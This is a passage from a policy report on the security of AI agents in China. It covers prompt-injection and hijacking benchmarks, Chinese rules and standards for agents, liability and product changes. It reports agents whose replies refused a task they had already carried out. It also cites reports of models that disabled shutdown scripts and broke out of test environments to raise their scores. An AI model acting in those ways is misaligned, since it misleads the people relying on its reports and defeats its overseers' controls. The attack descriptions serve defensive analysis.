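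OpenAI's coding agent Codex did about as badly as OpenClaw. With GPT-5.4, it failed 65.0% of the cases in each group. Comparisons with Codex and Claude Code are less exact, though, because both were probably tested on a smaller selection of cases. Their percentages can't come from 150 cases but match whole numbers of cases out of 60.

### US government evaluations

The US government has tested several Chinese models, though usually without the frameworks that Chinese companies sell with them. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment,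 hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The size of the difference is hard to judge from the ratio alone, since "twelve times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. CAISI's results for hostile users are easier to interpret. When testers used a common technique for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

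The US government had an interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek has also released newer models since then. But researchers in China, who had no such motive, later found those models to be among the weakest too, so politics probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result doesn't necessarily apply to other Chinese companies, since Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in hijacking tests.

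CAISI also helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, while the reverse was much less common. A developer who picks a less resistant model is therefore exposed to attacks designed for more resistant ones.

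Some government evaluations of Chinese models measure how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. CAISI's preliminary results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 include a test of how well it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network that had no defenders and that it could access from the start, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These results show what a person could deliberately do with Kimi K3, which makes good safeguards more important, but they don't show how easily an outsider could hijack someone else's agent.

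### Risk ratings and public disclosure

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that tests Chinese and foreign models together. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It rated models on cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that companies' assessments of their own models follow no common standard and that nobody checks them independently.

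In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Loss of control matters more for agents because they act on their own for long periods. Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the platform rates models, it wouldn't detect a difference like the one between KimiClaw and OpenClaw.

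The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. It called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The grades cover each company's overall conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about any particular agent.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of what developers disclose about 30 agents, found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework or compliance standard. Companies may run tests without publishing the results, but customers then have no way to check how well the safeguards work.

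### A Chinese weakness or a common one?

The fairest way to test the safeguards is to run Chinese and US models in the same agent on the same cases. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 117 harmful instructions, such as deleting data or sending secrets to a stranger. Each case ran three times on a real operating system, which the researchers restored afterwards so that one attack couldn't affect the next. They first published the work in May and later added a second agent, Hermes, from the US company Nous Research.

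| Model | Company's home | Harmful actions in OpenClaw 4.2.0 | Harmful actions in Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | China | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | United States | 58.1% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 40.6% | 46.7% |

The three Chinese models averaged about 66% in OpenClaw, compared with 52% for the US ones. In Hermes, the gap widened to 76% against 51%. Individual models varied widely, however. Qwen did about as well as GPT and Gemini in OpenClaw, and Gemini was closer to the Chinese models than to Claude in Hermes. GPT was far safer in Hermes than in OpenClaw, while Qwen was far less safe. Testing the models alone would not have predicted these changes.

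The figures are based on what happened on the computer, not what the agent reported. In roughly 3% to 5% of cases in OpenClaw, the agent refused in its reply even though it had already carried out the harmful action. This happened with all six models. A company that judges its agent by its replies would miss these failures, and so would a filter that checks only the final text.

Chinese and US models did respond differently to some kinds of deception. When the attacker in Hermes falsely claimed to be running an authorised test or debugging the system, Claude carried out fewer than 2% of the harmful instructions, well below its usual rate. The same claims made DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly more compliant.

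A malicious skill raised Claude's rate in Hermes from 46.7% to about 64%, and DeepSeek's from 75.5% to 82–83%. Claude was still safer, but its lead shrank by more than a third when the harmful guidance came from a source the agent was supposed to trust. This may be the more important result for ordinary users, since skills are easy to install and hard to scan.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did worst of the four models that Li and colleagues tested in OpenClaw. Attackers planted a lasting instruction in 81.3% of cases, compared with 54.7% to 64.7% for the three US models. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers selected the cases by trying the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw and keeping those that worked.

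The same researchers also tested other frameworks. In SeClaw, attackers planted an instruction in 20.0% of cases with DeepSeek and 6.0% to 16.7% with the US models. DeepSeek was no more likely than the US models to act on a planted instruction. In ZeroClaw, another security-focused agent, attackers succeeded in planting one in 63.3% of cases with DeepSeek but in less than 20% with each US model. Some frameworks can compensate for a weaker model, while others protect much less unless the model is already fairly resistant.

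*SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results. Its 2,000 attacks on agents without added defences succeeded 49.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, 64.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna and 85.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus. When the developers added their own enforcement layer around the agent, none of the attacks succeeded on these three models or on two others, including the small Chinese model Qwen3-8B. The agents still completed at least 83.6% of their tasks. Developers tend to get good results when they test their own defences, and determined attackers would adapt, so some attacks would probably succeed in real use.

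The evidence so far shows a weakness common to all agents and another in some Chinese models. DeepSeek's models have performed poorly most consistently, in tests by a US government body, researchers in China and a largely US-based team. The results for Qwen, Kimi and GLM are too few or too mixed to judge Chinese models as a group. Chinese frameworks are even harder to judge, because most comparisons run Chinese models in foreign agents. KimiClaw's result suggests that a Chinese product can be less safe than the code it came from, but MaxClaw, running on a model that Wang and colleagues didn't name, had the lowest failure rate of the six products.

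The gap between models is also smaller than the effect of a fairly simple safeguard. Zhang and colleagues added a skill that required the agent to state the effect of each action before taking it, and to refuse if that effect was harmful. In OpenClaw, this cut DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 71.5% to 18.2% and Claude's from 40.6% to 10.0%, so DeepSeek with the safeguard was much safer than Claude without it. The test contained only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often the same rule would stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

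## What do China's rules ask of agents?

No Chinese law specifically requires a company to give its agent a safeguard like the one Zhang and colleagues tested. China doesn't yet have a dedicated AI law, as the Supreme People's Court (2026) acknowledges in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*. Agents come under general laws on cybersecurity and civil liability, a few ministry rules, and some newer documents specifically about agents, which are much more detailed but have less legal force.

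The table starts with the most binding.

| Instrument | Type | Whom it mainly addresses | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (amended version in force since January 2026) | Law | Companies that run networks or online services, and makers of network products | Orders to correct the fault, fines, suspension of business |
| Vulnerability rules (2021) | Departmental rules | Makers of software and hardware, network operators, people who find flaws | Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law |
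| Generative AI measures (2023) | Departmental rules | Providers of AI services to the public | Orders to correct the fault, suspension of the service |
| Supreme People's Court Opinions (September 2026) | Guidance to courts on existing laws | Judges, and indirectly developers, providers and users | Compensation, usually only if the court finds fault |
| Implementation Opinions (May 2026) | Policy | Government departments, and companies through them | No penalties of their own |
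| Agent interconnection standard (June 2026) | National standard | Companies that connect agents to each other | Presumably nothing, unless a regulator or contract requires it |
| Agent behaviour standard (October 2025) | Association standard | Makers of agents for phones, computers and wearables | Nothing, unless the company has agreed to follow it |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Developers, operators and users | Nothing directly |

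### Laws and ministry rules

The Cybersecurity Law applies to agents because it covers almost anything that runs on a network. A company that hosts an agent platform has to protect its systems, keep network logs for at least six months and repair known flaws, as an online shop does. The national legislature amended the law in October 2025 and raised the top fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan. It also added an article on AI. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, calls the change mainly a policy signal because it creates no new binding duties for AI developers.

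The vulnerability rules, which three government bodies issued in 2021, affect framework makers more directly. A company that learns of a security flaw in its product must check it, arrange a repair, and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). People who find flaws generally can't publish the details before a fix is available. They also can't give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

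Two days is often too short to write and test a fix, so the state may learn of a flaw while every copy of the software is still vulnerable. The government can use that time to warn hospitals and banks, but its intelligence agencies could also use it to break into systems abroad. Users cannot tell whether this has happened.

In late 2021, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging library, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the library. MIIT suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too. Unlike Log4j, AgentScope and OpenSandbox are Alibaba's own products, and the reporting rules make no explicit exception for free software.

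Two sets of rules from April 2026 apply to some agents. Under the first, MIIT and nine other institutions require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. The second set covers humanlike AI and took effect on 15 July. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version applies only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts productivity assistants. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that handles budgets, but it may cover a virtual companion that also books restaurants.

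### What the Implementation Opinions ask for

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the Implementation Opinions on 8 May 2026, together with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. But the Opinions promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, 19 of the 38 points describe places to use agents, from factories to courts.

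Under the best-known provision, developers should separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and the final say over them. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised.

The Opinions don't list which actions belong in which class. In the budget errand, a developer might reasonably let the agent search the finance folder by itself, require authorisation before it emails the file to Lin, and leave any payroll changes to the user. AgentScope's allow, ask and deny rules could express this fairly easily.

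Giving users the final say is harder to implement, because they can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, once the agent has taken them. The Opinions also don't make clear whether a user who selects Kimi Code's Never Ask mode has exercised the final say in advance or given it up.

On supply-chain security, the Opinions call for closer management of the models an agent uses, the interfaces it calls and its extension tools, which would include skills and MCP servers. They also propose a shared warning system, which would suit the Claw products because they share code.

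How much a company has to do depends on where people use its agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to permit. They can require filing (registering the agent with the authorities), testing and product recalls. For entertainment, office work and other lower-risk uses, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platform rules and industry self-regulation. Geopolitechs expects an office agent to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection and logs. Agents for medical diagnosis or government approvals will probably also face certification and audits.

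The same code can fall on either side of this line. An AgentScope agent that sorts a company's mail is office software, whereas a nearly identical one that sorts hospital referrals is probably in a sensitive sector. Whoever deploys the code therefore determines most of the duties. A company can recall a flawed hosted agent by switching it off for everybody, but if the flaw is in published code, the company can only release a corrected version and hope that people install it.

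The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalties. They did not become enforceable on 15 July 2026, as has been claimed. That is when the separate rules on humanlike AI took effect. Filing, testing and recalls have to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator needs to rely on one of those to punish a company that skips these steps. Many of the other points only tell officials to "explore" or "study" something.

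Companies still have reasons to take the Opinions seriously. The agencies that wrote them also supervise the companies, and the CAC says it will work on supporting policies. The Opinions support creating mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Industry bodies may also set up voluntary credit ratings, with sanctions for offences such as hiding a product's defects.

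### Standards for identities and device agents

On 26 June 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation released China's first national standard on connecting agents. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes seven parts, which cover subjects such as overall architecture, identity codes and tool use. Every agent would have an identity within one management system. The state broadcaster CCTV presented this as a way to make agents from different companies work together securely and to cut development costs.

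If a company's agents now share credentials, giving each agent its own identity would help the company trace each agent's actions and block one without blocking the rest. The Implementation Opinions go further and propose registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates.

However, an agent's identity shows only which agent sent a request, not whether its owner wanted it sent. Suppose Lin's agent asks the user's agent for the budget file. If a prompt injection has taken over Lin's agent, the request comes from the attacker but still carries valid identification.

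Standards on agent security are at an earlier stage. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a 90-page report in spring 2026 that identifies 11 threats to agents and measures against each. It proposes eight new standards and gives priority to six of them over the next one to two years. These cover security testing, links between agents and the classification of applications, among other subjects. According to AI Safety in China, a basic security framework is likely to come first. (Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety.)

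The most concrete demands come from the China Software Industry Association (中国软件行业协会). Its *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) has been in force since 10 October 2025. The document covers only agents that run on phones, computers or wearables and work with other companies' apps, so it's more relevant to a phone agent like Open-AutoGLM than to an AgentScope service on a server.

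Under the standard, an agent has to explain its abilities, the permissions it requests and the data it will use, and get the user's consent before it starts. It has to ask again if the task requires more access. Permissions should be the minimum for the task and apply to one account on one device, so they don't silently carry over to a new phone. The agent has to keep a record of its actions that the user can review, and let the user change, stop or take over the task.

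An appendix lists actions that an agent shouldn't carry out for the user:

- closing an account, changing its password or authorising a third party to use it
- trading shares, funds or futures, or taking out a loan
- making payments or transferring money
- accepting agreements or signing documents electronically
- deleting data permanently, for example by emptying the recycle bin
- unlocking doors, safes or vehicles

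A second list contains sensitive actions that an agent may perform through another company's app if it shows a reminder and lets the user stop it at any time. These include sending an email and placing an order without paying for it. A shopping agent could therefore place an order, but the user would have to pay.

This is stricter than national policy. The Implementation Opinions promote agents for online shopping and bill payment, and call for research into "compliant payments" between agents. Companies that want to sell shopping agents have an obvious reason to follow the Opinions instead of the standard, and the association can't compel them to follow the standard. None of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot is among the organisations that drafted it.

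To avoid approval fatigue, developers should limit how often an agent notifies the user, though the rules don't specify how often is too often. The rules also favour agent makers in their argument with app companies. Other companies' apps shouldn't demand extra authorisation that interferes with the user's control, a provision that would have helped ByteDance in the dispute over its Doubao phone.

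### Framework 3.0

TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It drafted the document under the CAC's guidance, with help from specialist institutions, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement. It's the third version in as many years, and it gives agents their own category of risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides that category into four groups:

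- **Identity and permissions.** Somebody steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the agent has more access than it needs. It can then use tools or data without authorisation.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands the user, drifts away from the task or takes on an attacker's goal.
- **Tool calls.** An attacker takes over a tool or plants false data in its results, or the agent overloads the systems it calls.
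- **Memory.** The agent keeps information it should have deleted, remembers it wrongly, or stores something an attacker planted. Others may also steal what it has stored.

The groups overlap in practice. The hidden instruction in Lin's email enters through a tool result and changes the agent's goal. If the agent saves the instruction, it also becomes a memory risk, like the planted instructions that Li and colleagues tested. Sending the budget to the wrong Lin is a planning failure that can happen without an attacker. AgentScope's shared-workspace bug belongs mainly in the first group, because it gave one user's agent access to another user's files.

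By far the longest of the three appendices sets out a way to manage agent risk. The framework grades risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and matches the response to the grade. It gives separate advice to model developers, application builders, operators and users.

TC260's framework identifies safety problems with both open and closed models. Users and attackers can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't repair every copy at once. Closed models have safeguards that outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. The framework also warns about flaws, backdoors and poor configuration in development frameworks, skills and plugins. Coze Studio's old default, which ran a model's code with no isolation, would count as poor configuration.

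The framework uses "supply chain" differently from the Implementation Opinions. Under that heading, it discusses foreign governments cutting off China's access to chips, software and tools. It deals with malicious or faulty components separately.

The framework names prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, says the presenter of a CCTV interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Breaking these prohibitions carries no direct penalty because the framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar interviewed, argues that it will still affect companies because regulators can measure them against it. In the English version, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen adds that following the framework will help companies win users' trust.

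In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says China urgently needs regular professional testing to find backdoors in open-source components and measure the strength of guardrails. Another official says the intended system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm?

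The Supreme People's Court issued its 24-article Opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. 财新网's *AI治理* (2026) gives the document number as 法发〔2026〕10号. The prefix 法发 marks the document as guidance to lower courts, which is less authoritative than a formal judicial interpretation. The Opinions explain how judges should apply existing laws, including the Civil Code.

Liability depends on fault unless a law sets a different rule, so a person who suffers harm has to show that the developer, provider or user failed to take proper care. If a hijacked agent sent a company's payroll records to a stranger, the leak alone wouldn't make the platform liable. But the company could point to a missing approval step, or a flaw that the platform had known about for months, as evidence of fault.

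Agents may face a higher standard than chatbots. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, according to the official commentary, greater autonomy increases developers' and providers' duty of care relative to that of users. This makes sense because a user who hands over a two-hour task can't supervise each step. The court treats AI in robots and other machines more strictly.

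Judges have reached different results in cases about false statements by AI. The Supreme People's Court's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) mentions one case in which the provider wasn't liable and another, about an invented criminal charge, in which it was. It also reports that the court's adjudication committee thinks judges should restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

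The Opinions also give open source some protection. Courts should consider the licence, the publisher's security measures and how much it disclosed. According to the Supreme People's Court's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a person who provides a code module for free and has publicly explained its functions and security risks may escape liability.

That protection may be narrower than it sounds. It appears in the Opinions' section on intellectual property, so it fits a dispute over copied code better than one over an agent that deleted a customer's database. A court could apply the same reasoning to both, but that isn't guaranteed. 刘 (2026) reports in *涉AI换脸拟声、“AI幻觉”侵权等，最高法发布首个人工智能纠纷案件裁判规则* that Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the court, says the Opinions can't cover every type of AI case.

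### From demands to safeguards

Most of these demands correspond to a safeguard that at least some agent software already has. The table gives the closest match for each.

| Demand | Main source | Technical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the user's decisions from the agent's | Implementation Opinions | Allow, ask and deny rules |
| Keep the final say with the user | Implementation Opinions, association standard | Approval steps, a stop control, snapshots that allow changes to be undone |
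| Give only the access a task needs | Association standard, Framework 3.0 | Narrow permissions, temporary credentials |
| Identify each agent | Interconnection standard | A separate identity and login for each agent |
| Make actions traceable | Implementation Opinions, association standard | Logs of tool calls that the user can read |
| Secure tools and components | Implementation Opinions, Framework 3.0 | Skill reviews, approved dependencies, signed container images |
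| Block and contain harmful behaviour | Implementation Opinions | Sandboxes, network limits, checks on each tool call |
| Protect stored information | Framework 3.0 | Separate memory for each user, limits on what an agent may save |
| Repair and report flaws | Cybersecurity Law, vulnerability rules | Prompt security updates, a contact for people who find flaws |

The requirements are much less specific than the safeguards. A developer could satisfy the call for "behavioral guardrails" with a microVM or with one line in a system prompt, although only the microVM would still restrict the agent if the model misbehaved. Neither the Implementation Opinions nor the association standard sets a maximum attack success rate or a default permission mode. China's rules on generated content have so far been far more precise. The national standard specifies the size of the keyword list and the share of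 test questions a model should refuse.

### People who only publish code

A developer who puts an agent framework online and runs no service has few specific duties. Content rules mostly apply to whoever offers a service to the public. Filing and testing requirements would apply mainly to companies that use the code in sensitive sectors. The association standard is voluntary and covers only device agents, but it applies to the people who design and develop them as well as those who run them.

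The Implementation Opinions also encourage companies and universities to take part in open-source agent frameworks and to make agents compatible with open-source chips and operating systems. One stated aim is greater international influence.

The duty to report vulnerabilities is the main exception. A company like Alibaba almost certainly counts as the provider of the frameworks it maintains, even though it charges nothing for them. It's less clear whether a volunteer who publishes a small tool counts too.

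Publishers also have a good legal reason to describe their software's risks openly. A judge might not regard the comment about missing isolation in Coze Studio's settings file as a public explanation, and AgentScope's early Python tool came with even less warning. Both projects could have put a plain statement at the top of the installation guide with very little effort, and it would have helped users regardless of how a court viewed it.

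None of this protects a company's other business. ByteDance is a publisher when somebody downloads Coze Studio, but when it hosts the platform itself, it has all the duties of a service provider.

### Flexible guidance or a binding law?

Supporters of the current approach argue that agents change too quickly for detailed legislation. Wen favours adjusting safety measures as risks become clearer, so that low-risk products face lighter requirements. In April 2026, state media published two articles with a similar argument, that a comprehensive AI law would be premature and too rigid. AgentScope's change to its default for reading files gives this argument some support, since a law prescribing the earlier behaviour would soon have been out of date.

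Other Chinese scholars want the national legislature to pass an AI law. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft, according to The Legal 500. A proposal led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. A shorter draft from Nanjing University sets out separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. A law along those lines could define the duties of code publishers to the people who install their code.

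The case for binding rules seems strongest where customers can't judge a product for themselves. Self-assessment doesn't help them much if the company keeps the results private, as most agent developers do. Rules could require companies to publish test results and unpatched flaws without prescribing any particular technology, which would avoid much of the rigidity that opponents fear.

Experts also disagree about how much attention loss of control deserves. Geopolitechs reports that many US experts worry about agents evading limits and acquiring resources on their own. Many Chinese experts consider such scenarios unrealistic, because people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. The Implementation Opinions mention loss of control but focus on everyday risks and industrial use.

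TC260 took the danger more seriously four months later, when Framework 3.0 made preventing loss of control one of its five principles. The framework cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of others that broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. Caps on access still help, but the models in those cases got past limits that people had already set.

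## Have the rules changed what companies release?

Chinese companies have removed features from hosted products because of new rules, and some have become more cautious about releasing their most capable models. But there is little sign that official guidance has changed the published code of their agent frameworks.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a rule caused a change. Companies update their software every few weeks, and Chinese agencies issued documents on agents throughout 2026, so almost any change came soon after one of those documents. The evidence is stronger when a change takes effect on the same day as a rule and affects the features the rule covers, especially if several competitors make the same change at once.

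### Official warnings about OpenClaw

National and local officials reacted to OpenClaw in opposite ways. Several local governments offered financial incentives for projects like it, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026). The national computer emergency response team warned on 10 March 2026 that attackers could take full control of OpenClaw because of its extensive permissions and weak default settings. The team cited existing cases of prompt injection, operating mistakes and malicious plugins.

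The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts". Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists official updates, strict limits on internet exposure and least privilege among the recommendations. The Chinese news site Huanqiu carries the ministry's more detailed advice for particular settings. The ministry advises developers to run the agent in a virtual machine or sandbox, deny it administrator rights, block dangerous commands and have a person approve important operations. It advises offices to put the agent on a separate part of the network and keep complete logs.

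The ministry prepared this advice with agent providers and security companies, so some companies may have helped write advice they needed to follow. They could have included safeguards they already had or planned to add.

Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received stricter notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees also couldn't install it on personal phones that used the company network. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that several recipients had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. China's central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from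 government computers and issues security guidelines*.

A later warning said industrial companies should not, in principle, give OpenClaw system-level permissions. Huanqiu reports that the warning cited more than 80 disclosed security flaws and said the agent might ignore an operator's valid commands and damage equipment.

On 22 March, the emergency response team and a national cybersecurity association issued guidance for cloud providers, developers and users. Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026) says that ordinary users should install the agent on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that many copies of the agent were directly exposed to the public internet.

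These acts clearly affected where people could use OpenClaw, but their effect on the Chinese versions is much harder to find. ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu don't seem to have publicly attributed any change in their Claw products to the March guidance. The weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in April don't show whether the guidance had an effect, because some of the tested versions may predate it.

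Hosted Claw products follow one recommendation by keeping the agent off the user's own computer, but cloud companies already had commercial reasons to offer them. The workplace restrictions may have strengthened those reasons by creating demand for versions that employers could control, though there's no direct evidence of this.

Rivalry with foreign companies may also influence official warnings, since a warning about a foreign coding agent could help its Chinese competitors. According to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026), Chinese authorities warned in July 2026 about security risks in older versions of Claude Code, and Anthropic replied that it had never authorised people in China to use the product. Rivalry explains warnings about OpenClaw less well, because several Chinese companies sell products based on its code.

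Governments with less at stake commercially had similar concerns. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), issued on 28 May, describes serious risks from agents that use tools on a person's behalf. The known flaws gave any responsible company enough reason to improve its version, so a later fix wouldn't by itself show that the Chinese guidance had worked.

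### The Doubao phone

The dispute over ByteDance's phone agent began in early December 2025, when ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a limited-edition phone with the Doubao agent built into its operating system. The agent could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps.

Many of China's biggest apps blocked it within days, according to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026). They included Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its payment affiliate Alipay, and Tencent's WeChat, which said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls. Banks objected that they couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's.

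The app companies thus withdrew the access that made the phone useful. Any limits ByteDance then placed on the agent would have followed this commercial pressure, and no regulator is known to have required them. When Sacks visited Beijing shortly after the release, industry contacts told her that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether and how to intervene.

AI agents on phones had security problems. One user found that a bank balance visible on the phone also appeared on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. A Chinese research institute tested six phones with AI agents and found that the agents could read bank card passwords and chat logs without notifying the user. Some agents also kept their special access after they finished ordering a ride.

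But the companies that blocked Doubao also had a commercial interest in doing so. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". If an agent orders dinner or buys a ticket, the user spends less time in the shopping or messaging app, which loses traffic, data and advertising revenue.

Alipay's conduct gives the commercial explanation some support. It blocked ByteDance's agent but let agents reach food delivery and financial services inside Alipay through its own portal, Zhixiabao, which kept customers in Alipay. Its security argument may also have been sincere, because a controlled connection can be safer than an agent that taps the screen.

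A few weeks earlier, WeChat users had reported that Tencent might be blocking Huawei's assistant from starting calls. This suggests that Tencent's concerns extended beyond ByteDance, but it doesn't show whether they were about security or rivalry, because Huawei's assistant could raise both.

Existing guidance had no obvious effect. The app companies blocked the phone even though the Chinese software association's standard for device agents, which favours agent makers on access to other apps, had been in force for about two months. The Implementation Opinions appeared five months after the dispute, so if there was a causal link, the phone probably influenced the policy.

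Despite the dispute, the underlying technique is still available in published software, since Zhipu's Open-AutoGLM works in much the same way. An app may still block the agent, but that would be the app company's decision.

### Custom characters that disappeared in July

The strongest evidence of a rule changing products comes from a different kind of software, the chatbot apps Doubao and Qwen. They let users create named assistants, tutors, role-playing characters and companions, each with a fixed personality and way of speaking. The apps called these "agents", although many probably chatted without using tools.

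The CAC and four other agencies published final rules on humanlike AI on 10 April 2026, after a draft in December. AI Safety in China describes several changes that made compliance easier, including narrowing the rules to continuous emotional interaction. The draft had required a person to take over in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, but the final version instead requires the provider to take necessary steps to help and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

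The rules became stricter for children. They ban virtual partners and family members for minors, require parental consent for users under 14 and call for separate modes for different age groups. A company offering millions of user-made characters would have to know what each character does and roughly how old each user is.

The rules took effect on 15 July. Tencent had removed a custom-character feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao then announced its own feature would go offline on 15 July. Qwen planned to disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions by 15 July.

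Doubao attributed the removal to "product function adjustments", but the consultancy Trivium China said in *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) that ByteDance and Alibaba were both responding to the rules. Alibaba was taking its feature offline until it could work out how to comply.

Trivium's explanation is much more convincing. Cost or weak demand might lead one company to drop such a feature, but three competitors removed similar ones within about six weeks, and two set the day the rules took effect as the deadline. Cost and weak demand may still have made the decision easier.

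The companies seem to have removed more than the rules required. Tutors and productivity assistants are exempt, but both apps disabled all user-made agents, probably because users write the characters themselves. Someone could create a history tutor and later treat it as a girlfriend, and the provider would have to inspect private conversations to notice. Disabling the feature avoids that problem and the cost of checking users' ages.

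Users bore much of the burden of this caution. Qwen's users would lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations, and Doubao's users would be unable to view or recover their data in the app after 15 October. Some users protested. Even exempt users, such as an adult with a language-tutor agent, had to start again elsewhere.

**In this case, companies changed their hosted products but apparently not their published code.** Developers can still use ByteDance's open-source Coze Studio to build a character with the same instructions, and its latest known version dates from February, two months before the final rules.

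### Caution about the most capable models

Chinese companies took further steps in the second half of 2026, mostly to limit what people could do with their models. These steps affect agents because the backbone model determines much of what an agent can do, but they don't add permissions or a sandbox to the framework that calls the model.

Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad, announced on 14 August that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

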